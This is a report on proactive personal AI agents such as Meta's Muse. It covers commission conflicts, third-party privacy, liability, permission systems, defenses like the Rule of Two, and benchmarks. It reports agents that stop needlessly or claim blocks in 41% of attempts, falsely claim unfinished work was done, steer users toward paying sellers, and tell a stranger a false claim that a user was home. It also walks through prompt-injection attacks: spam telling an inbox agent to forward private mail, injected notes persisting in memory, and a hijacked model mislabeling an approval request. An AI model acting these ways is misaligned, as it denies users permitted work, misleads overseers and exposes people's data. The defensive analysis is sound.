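Shops and search engines have always had such conflicts, but an agent makes them harder to see. A search page with ads at the top still shows competing results underneath. An agent may present a single flight, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the user may never see the options it rejected or how it weighed them. Meta also wants to remove the shop's website from the process. Osmonbekov describes a standard that Meta is developing with Walmart, Shopify and others, under which people's agents would deal directly with businesses' agents.

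The agent also has a lot of information about its user, including emails showing that the traveler must be in Denver by three and that her employer pays for changes. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, warns that an agent may have more information than the seller about how much a person is willing to pay. A human travel agent might know this too, but wouldn't have read all her email. Hardly anyone would sue over such small losses, but if 10 million people each lost $8 a year, the total would be $80 million.

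How well an agent serves its user also depends on which shops let it in. Amazon has blocked Muse, so someone who asks Muse for the cheapest kettle may miss Amazon's price, however loyal Muse is. Azhar thinks Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue, which was $68 billion last year. Most of that came from sponsored listings, which agents don't browse. Yet Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other retailers' sites. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon doesn't tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Those users therefore can't tell whether the agent is loyal to them.

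The main reply is that a company that cheats its users will lose them. That would be expensive for Meta, whose apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more. But the threat of losing customers only prevents disloyalty that customers notice. A better reply is that the case for expecting disloyalty so far rests on motive and opportunity. Genasci Smith and colleagues, for example, describe an imaginary agent that books a pricier affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

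### How the companies say they will make money

| Source of income | Where it applies | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Dots, Duet, and Muse for heavy users | Users who renew, and low computing costs |
| Commission on purchases | Instinct, and planned for Muse | More purchases, more expensive ones, and sellers who pay |
| Advertising | Ruled out by Instinct; not planned for Muse, according to Meta | Whichever seller bids the most |

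Muse is free for most purposes. Its two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. The rest of the income is supposed to come from businesses. 李's *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路* reports that in October 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Muse contained no ads and that Meta had no plans to add any. Meta had not yet disclosed the rate of the commission it would charge merchants, which merchants would pay it or when it would start.

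In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) also promised that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual computer, with Meta's ad systems. If Meta keeps this promise, telling Muse about a bad back won't lead to mattress ads on Instagram. The promise doesn't clearly cover purchases that shops report to Meta, as many do to measure their advertising. It also doesn't resolve the conflict over commissions, because Muse could favor a seller who pays one even if no conversation reaches the ad systems. Meta may also use the conversations to train its AI models unless the user opts out.

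In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, Battelle (2026) doesn't expect the promise to last. He points to WhatsApp, which had no ads for years and then got them under Meta. Battelle argues that advertising is the foundation of profits at Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, and that none of their agents will really work for the user. This goes too far for Apple, which gets most of its revenue from selling devices. Azhar draws the opposite conclusion about Apple, arguing that a company selling expensive hardware doesn't need referral fees from a travel site.

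Shinn, Instinct's founder, rejects advertising too. According to 虎嗅网's summary, Shinn argues that an agent smarter than its user and directed by advertisers could become a very dangerous persuasion machine. Instinct plans to stay free for consumers and take a commission from businesses, as Apple Pay and American Express do. Purchases through Instinct already run at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel.

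Commission is probably better than advertising. An advertiser pays for influence whether or not the purchase suits the buyer, while a commission depends on a completed sale and can be lost if the buyer returns the goods. But the comparison with American Express is weak because a cardholder chooses the shop, whereas Instinct may choose it for the user. If every seller paid the same flat fee, Instinct would have no financial reason to prefer one over another. With a percentage, it earns twice as much from a $600 flight as from a $300 one, and nothing from a seller who doesn't pay commission. It presumably also earns no commission for finding and canceling forgotten subscriptions, one of Shinn's favorite examples.

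Subscriptions avoid most of this, since OpenAI gets the same $20 whichever airline a dot recommends. But a proactive agent uses computing time all day, so a company charging a fixed monthly fee earns more if the agent checks two travel sites instead of ten. That would make the agent less thorough without biasing it toward any particular seller. A company can also combine subscriptions with commissions, so a subscriber's agent may still favor sellers that pay them.

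### What a user can check

According to Meta, users can look up every action Muse has taken, along with the ones it is planning. This audit trail is useful for checking whether the agent is competent and stays within its limits, because the traveler can see that it booked the wrong Friday or sent an email she hadn't approved. The trail is less useful for checking loyalty unless it also lists the flights Muse passed over.

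She can ask for that list, with the seller and total price of each option, before she approves a purchase, and then look up the same flight on the airline's website. Checking is worthwhile for expensive purchases, but a few spot checks won't reveal a slight bias. If an agent steers one booking in twenty, someone who checks ten bookings has only a 40% chance of catching one. If she did find a more expensive booking, she couldn't tell whether the agent had been disloyal or just made a mistake.

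Independent auditors could do much better by sending the same request from hundreds of accounts and checking whether sellers who pay commission come up more often than their prices and quality would explain. The Open Markets Institute wants policymakers to require audits of agents, though its proposal isn't limited to shopping.

A user can also replace a vague request with a rule, such as "Book directly with the airline unless another seller is at least $30 cheaper". An agent that favors Expedia would then have to break the rule, and the user could see this in the approval request. Asking the agent whether its maker earns a commission is less reliable, because the model may not have been given the answer. The company's terms are a better place to look, but Genasci Smith and colleagues report that no rule requires makers of agents to disclose conflicts of interest in a standard way. Under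 guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, people who endorse products should reveal who pays them. In theory, these guidelines apply to agents too, but it isn't clear whether anyone will enforce them.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes removing the conflict of interest, rather than monitoring it, by giving users agents they control. This would need public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own. The paper also calls for open technical standards and for regulation to stop platforms from shutting such agents out, as Amazon did with Muse. OpenClaw comes close to this, since it runs on the user's own machine and earns no commission for Meta or Expedia. But it doesn't have to ask for approval, so users who want an agent that better serves their interests may currently have to accept weaker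 limits on what it can do.

### People who never agreed

An agent that reads its user's messages also reads what other people wrote to that user. On August 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarize, draft and send texts in Apple's Messages app on a user's computer. The user can approve each outgoing text or let ChatGPT send texts automatically. Texting a dot, by contrast, doesn't expose the user's other conversations.

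Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* considers how the plug-in affects people who message its users. Messages between iPhones are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. But if the recipient has connected ChatGPT, OpenAI also processes the text. The sender has no say in this and may never find out. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that messages stay on the user's computer and that it doesn't save them to its servers, although users can choose to store conversations in the cloud.

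Martin Shelton, who wrote the newsletter, considers this a problem of human trust more than of technology, because a friend could always take a screenshot of a message, so no encryption can fully solve it. But people usually take a screenshot of a particular message for a particular reason, whereas an agent can routinely read whole threads, and in a group chat only one member has to let it in. Part of Shelton's advice is therefore to consider whether the person you're texting will respect your privacy.

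An agent's memory can also hold information about people who don't use it. In one of Meta's own examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. A restriction can reveal an illness or a religion, and the friend shared it with the host, not with Meta. Only the host can tell Muse to forget it. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that privacy law needs to cover how data moves between services as well as how companies first collect it, because agents get much of their data from sources other than the user. European data protection law exempts what people do for purely personal reasons, but not the companies that supply the tools they use. How much such a company owes the friend is unsettled.

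Other people may also deal with an agent without knowing it. Matt Robb, a tech reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle buyers' messages for a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace, and gave it his address as the pickup location. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Muse accepted a lower offer and sent the buyer the address. The buyer drove there with his wife and daughter, and when he texted from outside, Muse replied that Robb was home, though Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it remained unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

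The buyer had not agreed to any of what Robb had authorized. The messages came from Robb's account and read as if Robb had written them. A California law in effect since 2019 prohibits using a bot to sell people things while misleading them about what it is, but only if there is intent to deceive. A seller who doesn't know what the agent is writing may have no such intent. A simple remedy would be for agents to identify themselves as AI in their first message to a stranger.

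In the interview that 虎嗅网 published, Shinn describes a more elaborate arrangement between Instinct users, a "trust network" in which people choose what each contact's agent may see. A couple might share nearly everything, while a colleague's agent might see only free time and emails about a joint project. If another agent tries to see more than it is allowed to, the user's own agent raises an alarm. This gives both people a say in what is shared, but only if both use Instinct.

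### Who pays for a mistake

If the traveler's agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong Friday, the airline has sold exactly what the agent ordered, so the loss falls on her unless someone else has agreed to cover it or the law requires them to. Some sellers state this in their terms. The *Terms of Service* of Unity, which sells software for making video games, make customers responsible for any AI agent that buys through their account.

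US contract law generally takes the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody looked at the terms. The drafters' comments treat the program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and left courts free to adapt the definition.

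Section 10 lets people undo some mistaken transactions, but it fits the traveler's case poorly. It covers a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website. The shopper can undo the order if the site gave her no chance to correct the error, provided that she reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The traveler made no error herself, and the airline's site probably showed a confirmation page, which her agent clicked through. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

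The same reasoning could apply to a sale. If Robb had been selling his keyboard in one of these states, the buyer could have argued that Muse's acceptance of the lower price was binding. Robb could have answered that he never authorized Muse to agree on a price. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give instructions the buyer never saw.

Card protections may not help either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but Congress wrote that limit with thieves in mind, and the traveler gave her agent permission to shop. She would have a much stronger claim if the agent bought the ticket after she refused the approval request. The law is unsettled for cases in between, such as when an agent misreads a spending limit.

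Meta lists extra protections for Muse users who pay through Link, Stripe's payment service: cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. These are mostly ordinary shopping protections. The return guarantee could help if the agent orders an eligible sweater in the wrong size, but Meta's list doesn't include a general promise to pay for the agent's mistakes.

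Purchase protection doesn't cover messages an agent sends by mistake, and a refund can't undo a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive medical information. In Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said agents could cause both kinds of harm.

How much the agent's maker has to pay depends partly on the country. Muse had still not reached the European Union in early December, but Meta launched it in the UK in late November after revising its terms in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator didn't say which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). But *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compared the British and American terms and found that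 Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK. For example, Meta could have to cover the loss from a wrong ticket in the UK but not in the US. UK law lets consumers disregard unfair contract terms, so a company has less to gain there from writing them.

In the US, calling software an "agent" can give a false impression of the law. A human agent, such as a lawyer or a real estate broker, owes the client a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that software can't owe this duty, because the law treats it as an instrument of its user, and it has no money to pay damages anyway. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the company that provides the software, because an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly.

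They therefore want Congress to impose it by statute, starting in fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commissions and stop steering users toward the companies' own partners in ways that harm users. Companies would also need informed consent to use people's data for anything beyond the task, including advertising and training, and explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, in their view, because few users have the time or skill to evaluate it. The Open Markets Institute also calls for such duties.

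Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would bar agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user and have providers register with the FTC. The FTC can already act against unfair business practices and might treat hidden steering of users as one, but its AI cases described in the brief concern exaggerated marketing.

It can also be hard to prove what a user authorized an agent to do. An agent usually signs in with its user's credentials, so an airline can't distinguish the agent from the traveler, and there may be no record of what the traveler approved. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that identify the user, the company running the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. An airline could then refuse to book a Friday flight if the traveler hadn't approved flying that day.

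## How permissions are built into current products

The limits on an agent currently come mostly from settings inside the product. Digital credentials that would show an airline what a traveler has approved are still only a proposal. Suppose a user wants her agent to email coworkers freely but ask before emailing anyone else. The software needs a way to check the recipient each time the agent tries to send a message.

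In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set permissions, then tried out five commercial agents. They left out systems that apply one policy to everybody, because people want different permissions. For example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants the details sent.

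### From a preference to a rule

Michael and Roesner divide the process into three stages. Some systems use more than one method at a stage, so the counts overlap.

**Specification** is how the user states a preference. Six systems accept ordinary sentences, such as "ask me before you email anyone outside the company". Five offer a fixed menu, often with choices like "always", "once" and "never", as phones do for camera access. Three put security labels on information so the software can keep private data away from public destinations. Two let users build rules from a set of conditions and actions, and one accepts any program the user writes. The other five give the user no way to state a preference.

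**Derivation** turns the preference into the policy that the software uses. Nine systems apply exactly what the user specified, and two translate it with ordinary code. Four use a language model to translate it, so users can write in plain English, but the model could misinterpret them, for example by counting a former colleague as a coworker. Seven predict the policy from the user's request or other context. If the traveler asks such an agent to tell a client that she'll be late, the system might infer that she permits one email to that client. She doesn't have to set anything up, but she never sees the rule the system inferred.

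**Enforcement** checks each action against the policy. Twelve systems use deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, and three of those also leave some decisions to the user. Most of the others have a language model judge the action or write the code that checks it. Michael and Roesner trust these less because a model's answers vary and a prompt injection that fools the agent may also fool the checker.

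The most dependable way to enforce the coworker rule is to have the user pick the company's address list from a menu and have ordinary code compare each recipient with it. That code will never let a stranger through by mistake, but it can't check whether an email to a coworker is a good one.

### Opposite gaps

The research systems mainly aim for little work for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the 21 fully achieves all three, but they list one system, FORGE, under all three headings, so "none" may be slightly too strong. The three other gaps they identify seem better supported. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The systems also cover a narrow range of threats, mostly prompt injection and the agent's own errors. Finally, nobody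 had proved that the enforcement code worked correctly.

*Tether* (November 2026) addresses that last gap with a policy engine that has machine-checked verification. The engine monitors an agent's processes, files and network calls. It also keeps track of earlier actions, so it might allow an email but block the same email after the agent has opened a confidential file. Verification can establish that an engine applies its rules correctly, but the user still has to choose good rules.

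Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, before Muse, dots or Duet existed. The agents were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork desktop agent, and OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT (in both chat and agent modes). For the chatbots, they connected a test Gmail account, asked for an email under each available setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, with no apparent way to approve anything in advance. By contrast, its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail without asking permission.

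Claude had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft is easy to delete, and by Horvitz's rule Claude is probably right to create one without asking. The problem is the label, because someone who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that nothing happens without her approval, and she could only ensure this by blocking the tool. Codex handled automatic review more openly. It had a switch that was off by default, though turning it on applied automatic review to every tool in the session.

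The researchers have worked hardest on limits that work without the user's attention and mostly neglected what happens when she changes her mind. The companies usually let her do so, but they rely on frequent questions or on an AI reviewer that she can't inspect and sometimes can't turn off.

### One email through Muse

Meta launched Muse three months after those tests. Muse combines automatic checks with questions. Suppose the traveler's replacement flight lands in Denver at 2:40, and she asks Muse to tell her client that the three o'clock meeting will start half an hour late.

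Muse works in a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software. Meta runs each VM in its cloud for a single user. Sheasha describes the VM as two isolated security domains. The first, called the runtime cell, holds the harness, the user's working files and the tools that Muse runs. The second holds the services that protect the user. Muse can have full administrator rights, but only inside the runtime cell.

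*MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum, reports that a user named Rohan Adwankar inspected his own Muse and found a container inside a virtual machine, which matches that part of Meta's description. This is one person's account, so other users' setups may differ.

Before writing the email, Muse reads the client's earlier messages. Anyone can send the traveler an email, so these messages could contain a prompt injection. Separate models inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to catch such attacks. Meta designed the rest of the system on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The company pays outsiders up to $130,000 for demonstrating a prompt injection that affects one user.

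Muse then needs to use her Gmail account. Her real credentials stay in secure storage outside the cell, and the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Muse uses surrogate tokens in their place. A hijacked Muse therefore can't give her password to a thief, but it could still try to misuse the account through its existing connection.

The email next reaches Sentinel, a separate program that Muse can't override. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel checks anything about to leave the machine against the existing permissions. The action goes ahead if a permission covers it. Otherwise, Sentinel prompts the user. Meta says Muse requests approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Permission to send email is therefore separate from approval of a particular message.

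The approval request goes directly to the traveler without passing through Muse's model, according to David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering. Otherwise, a hijacked model could draft an email sending her passport scan to a stranger and ask her to approve it as "confirm the new meeting time". The direct route prevents this deception as long as she checks the recipient and the attachment before approving.

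Once she does, the email goes out and appears in the audit trail. The database of Muse's work history sits outside the runtime cell, alongside Sentinel and the credentials, so a hijacked Muse shouldn't easily be able to delete the record of its actions. If the client had used an online booking page instead of email, Muse would have opened it in a browser that runs in its own virtual environment.

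These checks mainly cover authority and security. If Muse writes "4:30" in an email when the traveler said 3:30, the email still goes to the right recipient and contains no stolen data, so only the traveler is likely to notice the error.

### What Meta can still see

Sentinel protects the traveler from outsiders and from Muse's own mistakes, but it doesn't keep Meta out. At launch, Meta's policy barred the company from looking inside users' virtual machines, but Singleton acknowledged that it was technically able to. Some data also has to leave the machine during normal use. Sheasha says Muse sends out limited data for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (measurements engineers use to monitor a system).

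Meta has promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations, with a key only the user holds. The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields data even from the server's operator. Meta also plans to let selected security firms audit the source code, and to publish the finished program files with a public log so users can check what they are connecting to.

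In September, Meta promised this for later in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have released it by early December. Until it does, a Muse user depends on Meta to follow its own policy. Few researchers have worked on this problem. Of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review, only GAAP treats the agent's provider as a possible threat.

### How the other products compare

Products differ mainly in what an agent can access and how much it can do before it has to ask permission. Where an entry in the table is marked "unclear", the answer may be in the product's settings or terms, so the label doesn't mean that the maker is hiding it.

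| Product | What it can read | What it can do | When it asks, and standing permissions | Limiting or ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Services the user connects, and websites | Send email, fill in forms, buy things | Before email and purchases; existing permissions can cover other actions | Change access, disconnect a service, tell it to "forget" |
| OpenClaw | Files on the owner's machine, and connected accounts | Run operating system commands, use websites, send messages | No mandatory approval; acts within the permissions the owner sets | The owner can shut it down and delete its local files |
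| ChatGPT's plug-in for Apple's Messages | Texts on the user's computer | Draft and send texts | Before each text, unless the user allows automatic sending | OpenAI says it doesn't save messages to its servers; users can store conversations in the cloud |
| Instinct | Email, calendar and bank transactions that the user shares | Send email, make purchases, contact businesses | Offers help first in its founder's examples; the general rule is unclear | Users choose what each contact's agent may see; deletion is unclear |
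| Poke | Email and flight information | Answer email, set reminders, check in for domestic flights | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dots | Connected apps, and websites through logins in a password manager | Draft email, use websites, request refunds | Before purchases; before a refund request in OpenAI's example | Pause the dot, remove tasks; deletion is unclear |
| Duet | Connected apps such as Gmail and QuickBooks | Fill in forms, make payments | Before a payment in Anthropic's example; other actions are unclear | Unclear |

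OpenClaw and Muse have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, so she doesn't have to keep her files on a company's server, but an attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious email may reach anything it can reach on that machine. With Muse, the attacker would only get into an isolated environment in a data center, but Meta holds the user's data. Running OpenClaw at home is also less private than it seems, because an owner who picks a cloud-based language model sends it whatever the agent reads.

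The Messages plug-in's two modes resemble the extremes that Michael and Roesner found in earlier products. A user who is tired of approving texts to her sister can let ChatGPT send texts automatically, but a better menu would let her limit this permission to texts to her sister.

In Anthropic's sample conversation, Duet's payment request expires after eight minutes. If an expired request counts as a refusal, which security engineers call failing closed, the user's money is safe when she misses the request, but she might lose the last seat on a flight.

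Asking the user to approve each purchase limits spending only when they pay attention, but a preset cap doesn't depend on that. With a $50 monthly limit for groceries, an agent could reorder coffee without asking, but a tired user couldn't accidentally approve a $900 ticket without first raising the limit. A cap like this is useful for anyone who plans to let an agent shop, though they need to know whether it applies to each purchase or to the month's total.

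*How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that users can now also give the agent its own address and forward it selected messages instead of granting access to the whole inbox. The traveler could forward only her airline's emails. Muse would still receive notice of a canceled flight, at least if she set up automatic forwarding, but it couldn't find the client's earlier messages by itself.

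### Taking permission back

Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder once a user had let it read or delete files there. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were uninstalling the app or using the operating system's own controls, where available.

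Zhang and Wang's 2026 survey of 18 web agents, which Michael and Roesner cite, found similar problems. Options for revoking permissions were sometimes missing or deceptive, and there were cases where agents got broader access than users thought they were authorizing in a conversation.

Users can check whether a disconnection worked with Michael and Roesner's test. After disconnecting Gmail, the traveler could ask the agent to summarize her newest email, both in a new conversation and in an old one. If it can, the disconnection has failed. She can usually also withdraw access in her Google account's list of connected apps, which works even if the agent's own settings don't.

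None of this deletes what the agent has already saved. If the traveler's agent noted a client's phone number in October, disconnecting Gmail in December does not delete the note. Meta presents disconnecting a service and telling Muse to forget something as separate controls, and she may need both. XenoSpectrum reports that Meta also lets users view, edit and download Muse's files and memories.

Meta continuously backs up the data in a user's machine, which helps if something breaks, but a note deleted from Muse's memory may survive in a backup for a while. And if a company has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting the conversation won't remove its influence on the model. A user who objects to training is therefore better off opting out before connecting her accounts.

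A proactive agent can also keep working on a task after the user no longer needs it. An apartment hunter who signs a lease, for example, may forget that the agent is still checking listings and emailing landlords. Permissions that expire on a set date would stop the agent even if the user forgot about it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a way to decide which combinations of permissions are too dangerous. It draws on a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, and on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The rule concerns three properties of an agent:

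- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

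In Meta's example, an inbox assistant called Email-Bot reads a spam email containing a hidden instruction to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, because Email-Bot has to read the spam, have access to the private messages and be able to send email.

Without A, Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. This keeps the spam from reaching the model, but it also blocks email from new clients, and an attacker can still get through by hacking a friend's account. Without B, the assistant has no private messages to steal, but it can't do much for an inbox. Without C, it reads everything but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This version is still mostly as useful, and it is close to how Muse handles email.

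Meta claims that an attack on the version without B would have no meaningful impact. That seems right if Email-Bot runs in a test environment, as Meta suggests, but outside one, an agent with no private data could still send a thousand strangers a scam from its user's address. Meta does say that the rule isn't meant to cover spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

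An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It could first search the web without access to private data, then gain that access but lose the ability to communicate. A malicious web page from the first stage would still be in the model's context during the second, and the agent may well follow its instructions, but it could no longer send the data out.

Stored memory makes the rule harder to apply to personal agents. The rule treats a new session as a fresh start because the model's context is empty. But if Email-Bot reads the spam on Monday, saves the note "forward all invoices to this address" and loads it in a new session on Tuesday, untrusted text enters that session even if the agent reads only trusted email. Developers should therefore treat notes from untrusted sources as untrusted too.

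Meta also concedes that the rule works poorly where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, such as in background processes. Proactive agents do much of their work in the background. They read whatever arrives and have access to a lot of information about their users, and people want them to act in the outside world.

### Asking the user or fixing the limits

Both an approval request and a fixed limit could stop the agent from sending the traveler's passport scan to a stranger. Telling the agent not to send it is much weaker. Lambert, who built an assistant for his own phone, points out in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (2026) that an instruction in the prompt puts the control in the same place as the thing it is supposed to control. The model weighs the instruction against everything else it has learned and read, and in a long conversation the harness may shorten the earlier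 text and lose the instruction. Lambert therefore built the controls into the harness.

Asking the user works best for catching mistakes that depend on what she knows. The software couldn't learn from a rule that the client prefers a phone call, or that the traveler has changed her mind about the meeting since breakfast. Asking also covers situations that nobody foresaw. But each question takes the user's time, and it is useful only if she considers it carefully. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and gave each one less attention as the number grew.

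A fixed limit works equally well at any hour. If the email tool accepts only addresses from the traveler's contacts, a malicious message can't make it send email to anyone else, even if the message completely fools the model. But the tool will also block a legitimate email to a new client, and it won't stop the agent from sending her boss something meant for her husband, since both are in her contacts.

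Companies face the same choice with agents that run computer systems. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps engineers keep cloud services working. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which give an agent continuous access, preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the surrounding software environment.

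An AI reviewer can check the content of an email without interrupting the user, and it may catch a wrong meeting time, which a list of addresses cannot. But Michael and Roesner note that attackers who adapt to such reviewers can get past them, and users may not know when a reviewer has replaced their own approval. A reviewer makes more sense as an extra check within a fixed limit than as a substitute for that limit. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes protections at several layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness and the tools.

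Fixed limits can also make the remaining approval requests more effective. Suppose an agent sends 24 emails a week to coworkers and six to outsiders, and one email in a hundred contains a serious mistake. Over a year, about 12.5 emails to coworkers and 3.1 to outsiders would contain serious mistakes. Suppose also that a user who has to approve all 30 emails gets careless and catches only half of the mistakes, but if she has to approve only the six to outsiders, she reads them properly and catches 90% of the mistakes in them.

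| | Bad emails to coworkers per year | Bad emails to outsiders per year |
|---|---|---|
| She approves every email | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| She approves only emails to outsiders | 12.5 | 0.3 |

The second arrangement lets more mistakes through in total, but far fewer of them leave the company. With these figures, it does less harm if a bad email to an outsider is more than five times as harmful as one to a coworker. She also has 24 fewer questions to answer each week. If her attention didn't decline with the number of questions, having her approve every email would catch just as many mistakes in emails to outsiders and far more in emails to coworkers, and the only argument against it would be the time it takes.

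The choice is most difficult when the user isn't available. In Oh and colleagues' overnight rebooking scenario, the agent waits until morning for approval. If the last seat sells at 5 a.m., the traveler misses her meeting because the agent waited. She could avoid this if she thought to give the agent a narrow permission before going to bed: if an airline cancels her flight while she's asleep, the agent may book another that lands before the meeting and costs no more than $100 extra. Ordinary code can check the price and the arrival time, and a hijacked agent couldn't use the permission to email her passport.

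## Controlled tests of proactive agents and their users

Letting an agent rebook flights overnight helps the traveler only if the agent notices that the airline has canceled her flight, and she'll give it that permission only if she trusts it. Researchers study agents' performance and users' reactions separately. Benchmarks usually give an agent an invented inbox or phone and check what it finds and does. Experiments with people measure how users react when an agent interrupts them, asks for approval or acts without it. An agent can do well on a benchmark and still behave in ways that people dislike.

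### Scoring initiative

An ordinary benchmark gives the agent a task and checks the result. A test of initiative also has to check whether the agent finds the task by itself, and whether it takes no action when none is needed. *Proactive Agent* (2024), an early example, recorded people coding, writing and going about daily life, used a language model to generate similar events, and tested which tasks an agent would propose. Some newer tests also check whether the agent then carries out the tasks.

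*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and complete office tasks without being asked. The Microsoft researchers simulated six months at a company, including its email, chats, calendars, files and business systems. The agent sees one employee's workspace on a particular date and must list the tasks the employee still owes, such as a report that a colleague asked for by email, and then carry them out. The workspace also contains requests that the employee has already answered, requests meant for colleagues, and background material. Software compares the list with a hidden answer key and then checks what changed in the mailboxes, documents and records, so an agent can't pass just by claiming to have sent an email.

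There were 120 tasks to find. In an average run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 117 and missed three. It also raised 53 false alarms: about 28 requests that the employee had already dealt with, 17 that belonged to colleagues and eight pieces of background. Recall is the share of real tasks the agent finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{117}{120} = 0.975 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{117}{117+53} \approx 0.69$$

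Missed chances lower recall, and false alarms lower precision. The F1 score, the usual way to combine precision and recall, is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, or about 0.81 here. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.96, with 3.7 missed tasks and 6.7 false alarms per run.

F1 does not account for how much each kind of error matters to the user. Claude Opus 5 found 0.7 more tasks per run than GPT-5.6 Sol but raised 46 more false alarms. Claude's list is better only if a missed task does more than 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true of a contract deadline, but probably not of a request for meeting notes.

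The headline score is the average credit for completing the tasks and does not count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.65. Chen and colleagues had the agent carry out only the items on its list that matched the answer key, so putting a colleague's job on the list did no damage. In a real office, the agent might have answered a client twice or restarted someone else's computing jobs.

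Of the 17 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest headline score, 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 0.23. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one or two tasks per run but came seventh, because it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked in 41% of its attempts to carry out a task. Chen and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had authorized all changes in advance. Many of the models' questions were needless. For example, models often mistook two separate requests about the same account for conflicting rules and asked which to follow. But someone whose agent is about to write to a client may prefer a needless question to a wrong guess, so the ranking doesn't show which model would make the best personal assistant.

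False reports are a more worrying failure for oversight, because a user who relies on them has no reason to check the work. In 27.5% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 mini reported that it had finished the work when it hadn't made any change that counted.

### Knowing when to do nothing

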